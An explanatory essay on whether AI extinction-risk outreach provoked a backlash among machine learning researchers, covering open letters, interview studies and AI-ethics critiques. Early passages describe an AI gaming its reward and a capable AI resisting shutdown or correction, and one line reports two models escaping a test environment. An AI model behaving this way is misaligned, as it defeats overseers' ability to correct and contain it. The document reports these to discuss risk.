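# Backlash Against AI Risk Outreach Among Machine Learning Researchers

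## Who was being persuaded, and what would count as a backlash

Since about 2014, people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have been trying to win over the researchers who build it. This outreach ranges from private talks to open letters. Some researchers were persuaded, while others grew hostile to the argument, the people who make it, or the laws those people want. Strictly speaking, a backlash includes only the hostility that outreach caused, not disagreement that would have existed anyway.

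The outreach targets machine learning (ML) researchers, people in universities or companies who publish on or build programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Most of the people doing the outreach come from AI safety, which is research and advocacy on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The relevant part of AI safety concerns extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans or permanently removes them from control, which many writers call existential risk, or x-risk. AI ethics is a neighbouring field that works on harms AI does now, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers.

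Several of the best-known advocates of AI safety are eminent ML researchers, so outreach has often been an argument among colleagues. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) dispute the popular picture of AI safety and AI ethics as two warring camps. Neither field trusts technology companies to police themselves, and both support many of the same regulations. But many of their disagreements stem from a more basic one about future AI agents. People in AI safety generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics think the chance of this happening in the foreseeable future is negligible.

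The argument for extinction risk starts with companies trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks, including planning. Nobody can specify exactly what people want, so engineers train a system towards a measurable stand-in, which it may satisfy in ways they never wanted. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives a toy example: a program told to maximise its score in a racing game may drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. Engineers also cannot reliably tell what a trained system is aiming at by looking inside it. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong aim would have reason to resist shutdown or correction, since either would keep it from that aim, and it might succeed if it could out-plan the people in charge. Competition makes it more likely that some company will deploy such a system before anyone knows how to control it.

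### Outreach from 2015 to 2026

The first large effort to reach mainstream researchers was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, ran it without journalists and barred participants from repeating anyone's remarks without permission. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The programme covered jobs and law as well as extinction, and one afternoon was on whether AI might rapidly improve itself beyond human control. Within days, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a letter, which was an easy one for a researcher to sign. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential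 Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, describes it as a call for more research on robust and beneficial AI.

In 2015, some advocates were already worried about who was speaking publicly about AI risk. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, complained that the media kept returning to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, and pointed readers to a survey of what prominent AI researchers thought.

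By 2022 some of the outreach had become one-to-one. In February and March an interviewer took nearly a hundred ML researchers through the argument. That October, *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) summarized several years of conversations with 100 to 200 academics, most of them doctoral students. Most were more open than Hobbhahn had expected. But they disliked alarm, and were more likely to take the subject seriously if the conversation began with a technical problem, such as how to control a system or interpret its workings, than if it began with extinction. Even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on.

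The request grew much larger on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm done by AI, and public money for safety research. It did not call for a halt to AI development in general. The institute counts 31,810 signatures.

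Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, took the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, which asked for almost nothing. Its single sentence says that the world should give preventing extinction by AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The stated purpose was to make the subject easier to raise and to show worried people how many others shared their concern. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Meyer (2023) noted that many prominent signatories had not signed the pause letter.

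Later appeals asked for still more and reached far more people. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely; 134,015 people have signed. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That September, the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, made extinction risk a mass public concern.

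### What a signature shows

These lists of names don't reliably show who believed the warnings and who was sceptical. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warned of, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line".

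Most of their reasons concerned more immediate problems than extinction. They thought the industry was moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called it bad engineering for companies to release products they did not understand. Others worried about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs or weapons. Some did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought even a 1% chance of it would be reason enough not to build such systems.

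Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, and the two students deliberately over-sampled people at MIT, so their finding can't be used to estimate a percentage of all signatories. It does establish that signing does not always mean believing. People who stay silent, meanwhile, may already be worried. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the May 2023 statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, and said that many people held such worries privately. Hendrycks had an interest in saying so, but if private worry was at all common, a researcher who spoke up in 2023 may have held the same opinion for years, and a jump in public concern need not mean that anyone had been persuaded.

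### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

When outreach fails to win a researcher over, one of the following has usually happened, or several at once.

One possible outcome is that the researcher hears the case and does not change his or her mind. A public example is *Existential Risk?*, a June 2023 letter to readers of the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, whose writer expressed respect for the scientists behind the one-sentence statement but did not see the danger they saw. This outcome is disappointing for the advocates, but it is not a backlash.

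One form of backlash is what psychologists call a backfire effect, in which a message leaves its audience less inclined to accept the conclusion it argues for. For example, a researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% before a talk and, because of the talk, at 5% afterwards. Detecting this requires measuring beliefs before and after the talk, or comparing people who heard it with people who didn't. A single angry remark isn't enough, because the researcher may only be restating an old doubt more loudly.

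*Dislike of the messenger.* People can come to dislike the advocates without changing their opinions about AI, and may dislike advocates with whom they partly agree. Lambert (2026), *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, is an example. Lambert, an ML researcher, considers complete extinction so improbable that it is not worth discussing, and finds many employees of the leading labs out of touch, with a "religious energy" about them. Yet Lambert also defends Coxon's sincerity, deplores the personal attacks that followed the resignation, and thinks AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. A survey that asked only whether Lambert was "for" or "against" AI safety would miss nearly all of these distinctions.

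People can oppose a policy while accepting the danger it is meant to address. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a letter disputing the gloomier predictions about AI, and Fortune (2023) quoted its view that a pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors". The signatories did reject the forecasts of doom, but many people who had signed the pause letter also thought a pause unrealistic, so one can't infer much about someone's beliefs from that objection alone. Not all opponents of the pause letter wanted less regulation. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, objected that the focus on long-term risks distracted from rules and enforcement that were needed immediately.

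Each outcome would call for a different response. If blunt warnings lower belief, advocates who want to be believed should stop giving them. If the warnings don't change belief but make the advocates unpopular, the harm depends on how much they need researchers' goodwill. If researchers are resisting a particular bill, a gentler tone may not help, and advocates might do much better to propose a different bill.

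### How one could tell that outreach was the cause

Outreach caused a researcher's hostility if the researcher would have been less hostile without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so investigators have to choose from three substitutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the same people before and after a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. AI hardly changes during a talk, so any shift in their answers probably comes from the event. But people who attend a book talk have chosen to be there, some of those it annoys may leave before the second survey, and others may write what they think the hosts want. The audience was also a public one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts,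 a group closer to machine learning researchers, and covered how exposure to different safety arguments shifted their views. Neither design can detect resentment that builds up over months.

The method loses its advantage when the interval is years long. Hobbhahn found AI safety much easier to discuss as time went on, and offered several explanations: AI had become more capable, so people could picture the problem; the pitch had improved; and Hobbhahn had become more senior, and so more trusted. The conversations alone cannot show how much each of these contributed.

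A stronger method is to randomly assign people to read a blunt warning, a technical account of the same problem, or nothing relevant. The groups should then be alike on average in everything except the message, and events in AI that month affect them all equally. The weakness is that reading a paragraph in a questionnaire differs from following a real public dispute, where famous people are involved, colleagues are watching and a law is at stake. Most ML researchers have also heard the argument already, so even the group that reads nothing relevant has been exposed to outreach. An experiment without that group can show only that one message did worse than another, and both may still have helped.

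The remaining option is to compare researchers whom outreach has reached with those it has missed. But exposure isn't random, because people who already worry about AI read more about it and advocates seek out those who seem receptive. Career stage also complicates the comparison. In Hobbhahn's experience, professors and post-doctoral researchers were the most dismissive, which might reflect their stake in their existing research, their seniority over the person talking to them, or their memories of AI failing to deliver in the past. Someone comparing professors with students could easily mistake any of these for an effect of outreach.

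Co-authorship records have a similar limit. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics among 4,564 authors, after excluding the more than three-quarters who had only one paper. Such a map can show how separately the two communities work, but not that they dislike each other, let alone that an open letter drove them apart, since they came from different disciplines to begin with.

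Fast progress in AI is the most serious confound because it can increase both concern and resistance. Better systems make the danger easier to imagine, but they also put more money and careers at stake and bring regulation closer, which gives people new reasons to resist. Suppose, with invented figures, that hostility to AI safety rises from 20% to 35% among researchers who received outreach, and from 20% to 32% among those who did not. Hostility rose by 15 points in the first group, but 12 of those points would probably have come anyway, leaving 3 attributable to outreach. This estimate still assumes that, without outreach, hostility would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

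The effects of AI progress can hide a backlash or be mistaken for one. If new models raise concern about extinction by 10 points while clumsy advocacy lowers it by 4, a survey will show a net rise of 6, and the advocacy will appear to have worked.

The two are hard to separate by date because advocates tend to speak up just when AI has done something startling. The pause letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and the employees' letter of July 2026 came after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped a test environment. Lambert thinks the year's incidents and breakthroughs had made people more receptive by that September, so a kind of warning that had previously failed to catch on now spread. Lichtenberg gives more weight to anger about data centres, which most respondents had come to oppose in US polls in February and March, and to people's tendency to adopt beliefs they see others holding. Neither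 account attributes much of the alarm to the wording of the warning.

Participants in the dispute have drawn five conclusions from this record. Some think outreach created its own opponents by alarming or talking down to people who might have listened. Critics in AI ethics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, and that it deserves the hostility it gets. Many sceptical ML researchers say they reject the claims about AI risk and would do so however tactfully anyone put them. Others attribute the hostility to money and to organised opposition from those who stand to lose from regulation. Some of the people who gave the plainest warnings admit that they made enemies but think it was worth it.

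## The view that outreach made its own opponents

Some advocates of AI safety blame their own side for much of the hostility. They think most ML researchers started with no firm opinion about extinction risk and would have listened to a colleague who brought them an interesting problem. Many instead met someone who sounded like a missionary, used unfamiliar jargon, implied that their work was immoral and wanted them to change careers. A researcher who has had one such conversation will avoid another, and may well complain to the rest of the lab. If so, the advocates have lost people who never heard the argument properly explained and so never rejected it.

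If outreach made its own opponents, researchers must have been fairly open to begin with, the outreach must have put them off, and the bad impression must have lasted. There is decent evidence that they were open, some that alarm and pressure put them off, and hardly any that the bad impression lasted.

### Opening with extinction

Hobbhahn describes in detail what went wrong in his conversations with academics. As a graduate student in Tübingen, he gave talks on AI safety, co-founded a reading group, and presented a poster at two gatherings of roughly 150 and 200 doctoral students. When he began a conversation with extinction, people tended to suspect that he wanted attention or did not do serious research. Some felt he was asking them to act on a tiny chance of an enormous harm, an argument known as Pascal's mugging.

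Hobbhahn thought these suspicions were understandable. He would doubt anyone who said that overuse of fertiliser was going to wipe out humanity, because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. Someone who has never heard how AI might cause extinction is in the same position. On this account, the listener finds the conclusion absurd rather than offensive, because they have heard it before the reasoning.

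A reader of the post objected that Hobbhahn's own poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked what he would count as alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did get to extinction, but only after half an hour or so on other things. People also responded better when he expressed uncertainty, as in "there are plausible arguments, and even experts are highly uncertain", than to "We're all gonna die". He advised against telling academics to drop their 20-year plans because the world might not last that long, since most would think the speaker was crazy.

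He also came to regret trying to convince people at all. To someone new to the subject, he wrote, an eager persuader can seem like a Jehovah's Witness or a seller of fake Gucci bags. Trying to convert people also made him take criticism less seriously, because he assumed from the start that he was right. He switched to explaining why some people worry about AI and letting listeners draw their own conclusions, and found the conversations went better. Psychologists would call the problem reactance, the anger and counter-arguing people show when they feel someone is trying to take away a choice.

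Jargon caused milder trouble. Some academics thought "AI safety" meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. Doctoral students and post-doctoral researchers tended to ignore blog posts, where much of the safety literature had appeared, but took similar material seriously when it was written as a paper, even before peer review. One commenter had seen safety writers give new meanings to terms that academics already used, and had met professors who wondered why work on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs) seemed so disconnected from their own papers. Hobbhahn admitted that safety researchers sometimes duplicated existing work. Such habits could easily make a field look amateurish, but he mostly describes confusion, which he found a short explanation usually cleared up.

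His experience was much happier than these complaints suggest. Most conversations went well, some people took up AI safety because of them, and academics seemed to be growing more open. He gave several possible reasons, including that researchers of good academic standing now took the risks seriously, and that he might have lowered his standards. In a later review of the post, he reported that people had become much more receptive, and that they found the idea of building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it "quite intuitively scary". But by then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society and had spoken to few academics, so we can't tell from the review whether researchers had softened. It does suggest that a frightening message can work well on other audiences.

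Hobbhahn's account is good evidence that opening with extinction made people less willing to listen to him, but much weaker evidence of backlash. He was comparing two ways of starting a conversation, and a listener who dismissed the worse one may have left with the same opinion as before. He published no tally of the responses to each opening. His approach also did not explain all the differences between listeners. When asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he said it seemed to depend strongly on whether they already expected AI to transform the world soon, though he had met too few to be sure.

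The gentler approach also has a drawback. A researcher can agree that nobody understands how large models work inside without agreeing that those models might kill everyone. Hobbhahn noticed that many academics preferred relabeling their existing research as safety work to changing it. An advocate who wins this kind of agreement has avoided a quarrel, but may also have avoided discussing whether AI could kill everyone.

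### Interviews with 97 researchers

Vael Gates, then a post-doctoral researcher at Stanford, approached ML researchers more systematically. Gates interviewed 97 people in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 came from lists of submissions to two leading ML conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and five were experts others had recommended. Gates asked when they expected AI to match human abilities in general, then presented two arguments. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates also asked some of them whether they might want to work on these problems.

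*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains 11 of the 97 conversations. Gates recruited the researchers with an unsolicited email and an offer of payment, and the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The follow-up suggests that cold approaches about AI catastrophe don't generally make enemies. When Gates contacted the 97 researchers again five or six months later, 95% responded. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. A lasting effect could mean more scepticism, but people who felt harangued would probably have been less willing to reply.

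About three-quarters of the interviewees had already heard of AI safety in some form, and what they had heard had not stopped them from agreeing to talk.

Some interviewees were frustrated, and Gates took care not to add to it. Interviewees who had rejected the arguments were less likely to be asked about working on the problem, and those who seemed annoyed, or very unlikely to have changed their minds, were less likely to be asked whether they had. This was considerate and probably good outreach, but it means there are fewer answers from the people most relevant to a study of backlash. The reasons uninterested researchers gave had little to do with tone. They had other priorities or the wrong skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

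Gates still thought that how outreach was done mattered a great deal. Many of the people doing it came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and argument, and that funds and recruits for much of AI safety. Gates worried that younger members saw researchers as a crowd of "young, influenceable proto-EAs". What persuades people in the movement may not persuade people with different values, and established researchers have worked-out views that newcomers need to engage with. Gates compared the interviews to therapy, in which the relationship affects how open people are, whatever the arguments. Gates's friendly manner, technical knowledge and Stanford post had probably all helped. An interviewer without them might have had a much harder time, so the results show what a well-placed and careful person can do but are a poor guide to how outreach usually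 went.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates, 2022) describes a small follow-up study that Gates ran with Collin Burns. About 28 researchers, randomly chosen from authors at leading ML conferences, rated introductions to AI safety that advocates were giving to researchers. They repeatedly complained that the readings were too philosophical or speculative and dwelt on fear and existential risk. They wanted to hear from people in their own field and to see empirical evidence. Writing that seems natural within the safety community can therefore put ML researchers off.

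Some of these complaints are about manner, but a request for evidence is about substance. A researcher who calls an essay "speculative" may dislike its style or may think its claims unsupported, and advocates who hear only a complaint about style will revise the wording when the argument needs experimental evidence. The ratings also cover only the readings. Someone can dislike an essay without thinking any worse of the people who sent it, and the pilot did not check whether its readers avoided the subject afterwards. One commenter on *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* hoped for writing that would appeal to ML researchers while still stating the most pressing concerns directly, which is hard to do if those concerns are what the researchers dislike.

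### An accusation that spoils later conversations

A clumsy appeal to a researcher would do far more damage if it also led the researcher to dismiss better ones later. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety, has described how this could happen. He imagines a "doomer", a mostly hostile label for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe, who walks up to a researcher who is making AI more capable, blames them for "hastening the apocalypse", and demands help in opposing progress. The researcher tells the doomer to get lost. When someone else later makes a more careful case, the researcher assumes it is the same argument and dismisses it as stupid.

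Besides feeling resentful, the researcher now wrongly believes that he or she knows the argument. Psychologists have found a similar effect, called inoculation, in which hearing a weak version of an argument helps people resist a stronger one. A weak argument could therefore do the same harm even if it is delivered politely.

Byrnes would be glad if the leading researchers stopped their work, at least until safety work had made more progress, but thinks that trying to make them stop is counterproductive. In Byrnes's view, advocates should treat them as future allies and teach the argument patiently, bearing in mind that some reasonable people understand all of it and still put the chance of doom below 10%. Byrnes also fears that a movement built around sabotaging enemies would attract the wrong recruits.

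It seems plausible that accusations spoil later outreach, but Byrnes treats this as obvious and gives no real example. The one real conversation Byrnes mentions, on the chat server of the AI research group EleutherAI, went reasonably well. Byrnes guesses that the other person already accepted the danger, and that one can be blunter with such people about the harm their research does. If so, the effect of an accusation depends largely on what the listener already believed. Showing that accusations spoil later outreach would require following researchers from a first bad encounter to a second, better one, and comparing them with colleagues who had only the better one.

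### Asking people to leave their jobs

Outreach is most personal when it presses researchers to change their careers. Hobbhahn found that doctoral students knew moving into AI safety could mean publishing less and missing out on a post. He concluded that telling academics to drop their research was unreasonable from their perspective. He had more success suggesting a safety problem close to their existing work.

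In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He said he was not judging people who stayed at the companies building the most advanced AI, and acknowledged that they had information and resources that outsiders lacked. But he argued that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race, and asked the researchers to consider whether they wanted to be part of something that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink". The appeal is courteous, but it is still a moral accusation. Bengio was also using it to recruit staff for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

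Bengio was writing to people who already put safety first, many of whom did not need persuading that the danger was real. That made them closer to Byrnes's exception than to the stranger in the story. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had resigned a month earlier, told Time that colleagues stayed in their jobs because of a kind of fatalism. He said they took the race as given and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a decent chance of it spinning out of control. Their disagreement with Bengio is about whether leaving would help.

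Researchers had already been moving both into and out of AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains leaving Anthropic for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI companies' systems. Benton shared Coxon's fears but left before Coxon's public resignation and well before Bengio's call, so neither prompted the move. It is unknown how many people Bengio's letter persuaded or annoyed.

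The response to Coxon's resignation suggests that accusations do not always repel people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that important staff still working at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. Earlier resignations with similar warnings had not had that effect. Lambert noted that others in AI attacked Coxon personally. The supporters Nolan describes were Coxon's close colleagues, however, and an outsider making the same accusation might have received less support.

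Bengio's history fits poorly with the view that advocates created their opponents. For years he played down colleagues' warnings, and he now attributes this to motivated reasoning. He could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, so he believed what allowed him to continue it. ChatGPT changed his mind by showing him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. He does not complain that anyone had preached at him. He is recalling his own motives, and he may be harder on himself than on his former critics. But if researchers often resist warnings because they are attached to their work, a kinder approach would have achieved less than its supporters suppose.

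### Whether religious language made a backlash inevitable

The best-known version of the view comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned at length about the dangers of powerful AI, but began by urging people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He argued that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language that recalled religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought it was already clear then that "a backlash was inevitable", and that AI risk would divide people along cultural lines until nothing could be done about it. By 2025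 and 2026, enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions instead.

Amodei offers this as his impression and gives no evidence. He does not name the voices he has in mind, and he is discussing public and political debate, not the opinions of ML researchers. He also combines two complaints, one about strange language and one about the policies advocates wanted. Asking for the same policies in plainer words would have helped only if the language caused the backlash. Elsewhere in the essay he seems to blame the policies, writing that the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake "simply leads to backlash".

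Lambert sees a "religious energy" at the leading labs, and Lambert's friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic often complain about it, especially at Anthropic. This gives Amodei's complaint about religious tone some support among ML researchers, but their criticism applies to his own employees as well as to excitable people on social media. If outsiders form this impression from talking to staff, a sober style from a company's leaders may not remove it.

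Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was blaming the wrong people. He thinks the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, whose own language is more sensational and more religious than anything they object to. His example is the investor Marc Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone". Mowshowitz also thinks time played a part, because people begin to treat a warning as overblown when the predicted disaster has not happened yet, as they have with nuclear war.

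Mowshowitz also rejects the idea that sounding like science fiction counts against a warning. He argues that anyone who describes the likely effects of very powerful AI will sound that way, including Amodei, who opens his essay with a scene from *Contact*. He quotes Harlan Stewart, another critic of the essay, who complained that the AI industry discredits its critics by caricaturing their arguments and never says which critics it means. Mowshowitz concedes that advocates have made mistakes. He thought the 2023 pause letter was one, and said so at the time, and he thinks several proposed laws would have covered AI models that were too small. But he considers most advocates extraordinarily restrained, and warns that with enough restraint "no one hears what you are saying".

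Mowshowitz has no more data than Amodei. Both accounts predict much the same sequence of events, with loud warnings in 2023 followed by political resistance, so the sequence isn't evidence for one over the other. Knowing where the hostility was concentrated would help. If Amodei is right, it should be greatest among people who had met the most apocalyptic advocates. If Mowshowitz is right, it should be greatest where opponents of regulation campaigned hardest, even among people who had met no advocates.

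Amodei's own essay partly supports Mowshowitz. He writes that even modest measures, such as limits on chip exports and what he calls judicious regulation, have made little progress in the United States because AI stands to make trillions of dollars. By his account, Anthropic had argued for these measures cautiously throughout. If cautious advocacy for modest rules also failed, the tone of the loudest voices is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the gridlock. The gridlock was also less settled than it looked in January. By September, Lambert observed, some of the most extreme estimates of risk were the ones reaching a mass audience.

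### The people who did not want to talk

Almost all the evidence for this view comes from advocates describing their own conversations. They know which approaches felt awkward, and they have a practical reason to focus on their manner, which is the part they can change. They are less able to tell what their listeners thought. A polite listener may hide irritation, and advocates may take a blunt "no" as a reaction to their tone when it was a judgement on their argument.

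The people most likely to have resented outreach are the least likely to appear in these accounts. Hobbhahn could not record the thoughts of those who walked past his poster, and Gates could not interview those who deleted the email. Suppose, with invented figures, that an advocate emails 500 researchers and 100 agree to talk. If 60 of them come away friendlier, the advocate will remember a success. But if the email irritated 80 of the 400 who never answered, the outreach annoyed more people than it won over, and the advocate would have no record of it. The accounts could just as easily exaggerate the harm, since a few memorable arguments can make a harmless campaign look disastrous.

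Neither project had a comparison group of similar researchers who had not been approached, so neither can show how much hostility would have existed without outreach. The 2025 survey of AI experts measured their familiarity with AI safety, but an expert can be familiar with the field without having had a bad encounter with outreach.

When researchers object in their own words, their complaints about how advocates behave are often hard to separate from their complaints about the arguments. In one online discussion about how to reach AI researchers, a participant who worked on artificial general intelligence complained that people worried about extinction took over forums and used up colleagues' time, which is the sort of resentment this view predicts. But the participant also thought the arguments were weak, relied on unrealistic models of how an AI would behave, and ignored existing research.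 The participant advised advocates to stop sending philosophical arguments and come back with repeatable experimental results.

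## The view from AI ethics: extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics in AI ethics object to the subject of extinction as well as to the way advocates raise it, so better manners would not satisfy them. They think that talk of extinction takes attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. They also think it flatters AI companies by making their products sound almost all-powerful, and that it grows out of an ideology they reject. If they are right, outreach that gets policymakers worried about extinction does more harm than outreach that policymakers ignore.

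The objection is older than the open letters of 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of it in *Nature* in 2016. In 2022, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing current issues. The 2023 letters brought the objection a far larger audience and gave critics a specific grievance.

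### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The critics objected that the pause letter cited their own work, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). This well-known paper covers the biases and environmental costs of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a reply on 31 March 2023 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes much of the reply.

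Their main argument was that warnings about powerful digital minds encourage people to imagine a being behind the software. People who imagine one will trust a chatbot's answers too readily, and may blame the machine for harm that its makers did. On this account, even a sincere warning about extinction can work as an advertisement. The harms the four listed were the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices.

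They also rejected the idea that the only options were racing and pausing. Companies were racing to build larger models for profit and could choose otherwise, they argued, so the race was not a fixed path "where our only choice is how fast to run".

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were closer to the letter's position than other critics. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, they agreed that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real risks, though not in the way the letter implied. That June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A former academic director of CSER, replying in *Big bang, low bar*, saw such criticism as an attempt to sideline the subject.

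### The TESCREAL critique

The "Stochastic Parrots" reply also tied the Future of Life Institute to longtermism, loosely the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres later extended this criticism to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the first four look forward to technology that remakes human beings, a sudden leap in machine intelligence and life spreading through space. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning, many of whose members worry about AI. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine.

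Many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. The central claim of Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper, as given in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that the values behind this goal trace back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, sexism and other attitudes are still widespread among people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to escape accountability. This argument groups the people warning about AI with the people racing to build it. Torres thinks effective altruists have nearly the same vision of the future as their opponents the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

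The warning about extinction could be true even if the critics' history of the movement is correct. Alan Winfield's complaint about bad engineering, for example, did not depend on any opinion about the far future. Bristow and colleagues report similar objections, that the critique conflates distinct ideas and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its supporters believe. They add that the critics are unsure how many AI developers hold these ideologies. The movement's origins are more relevant to whom to trust. If one small and unusual group decides which risks are serious, outsiders have good reason to check its judgement.

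Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. According to their abstract, engineers can evaluate a system with a specific use, but AGI is too undefined for anyone to test its safety properly. AI safety researchers have a similar worry, that engineers can't tell what goals a trained system is pursuing.

### The argument from finite attention

Some people who make the distraction argument are ML researchers, not ethicists. In July 2023 Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* in the magazine Noema. They were responding to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, and objected above all to its claim that reducing the risk of extinction should be a "global priority".

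They accepted that a superintelligent AI could cause human extinction and thought the problem deserved some research, but they considered extinction very unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and raw materials, they argued, so it would have reason to keep people alive unless machines had taken over everything from mining to building data centres. They expected that to take a long time, with many opportunities for people to intervene.

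Richards and colleagues argued that putting extinction near the top of the list of priorities must push other problems down, because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly make sense if the aim is to stop a rogue AI, but could hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. They also claimed that working on present harms does not, in turn, get in the way of preventing extinction.

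Like some of the academics Hobbhahn met, they objected to giving so much priority to a tiny chance of an enormous harm. They pointed out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on deflecting one because other problems are more pressing. This comparison will persuade only people who already think extinction by AI is about as unlikely as extinction by asteroid.

Richards told an interviewer in September 2023 that politicians remember only a few things from a meeting. Extinction would certainly be one of them, he said, and it would take the place of something like a warning against using biased models to assess mortgages.

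Talk of extinction could plausibly distract from present harms, but finite attention alone doesn't show which topics would lose out. A minister who takes up extinction risk might spend less time on bias, or less time on something unrelated to AI. The minister might also become interested in AI, and so start asking about bias.

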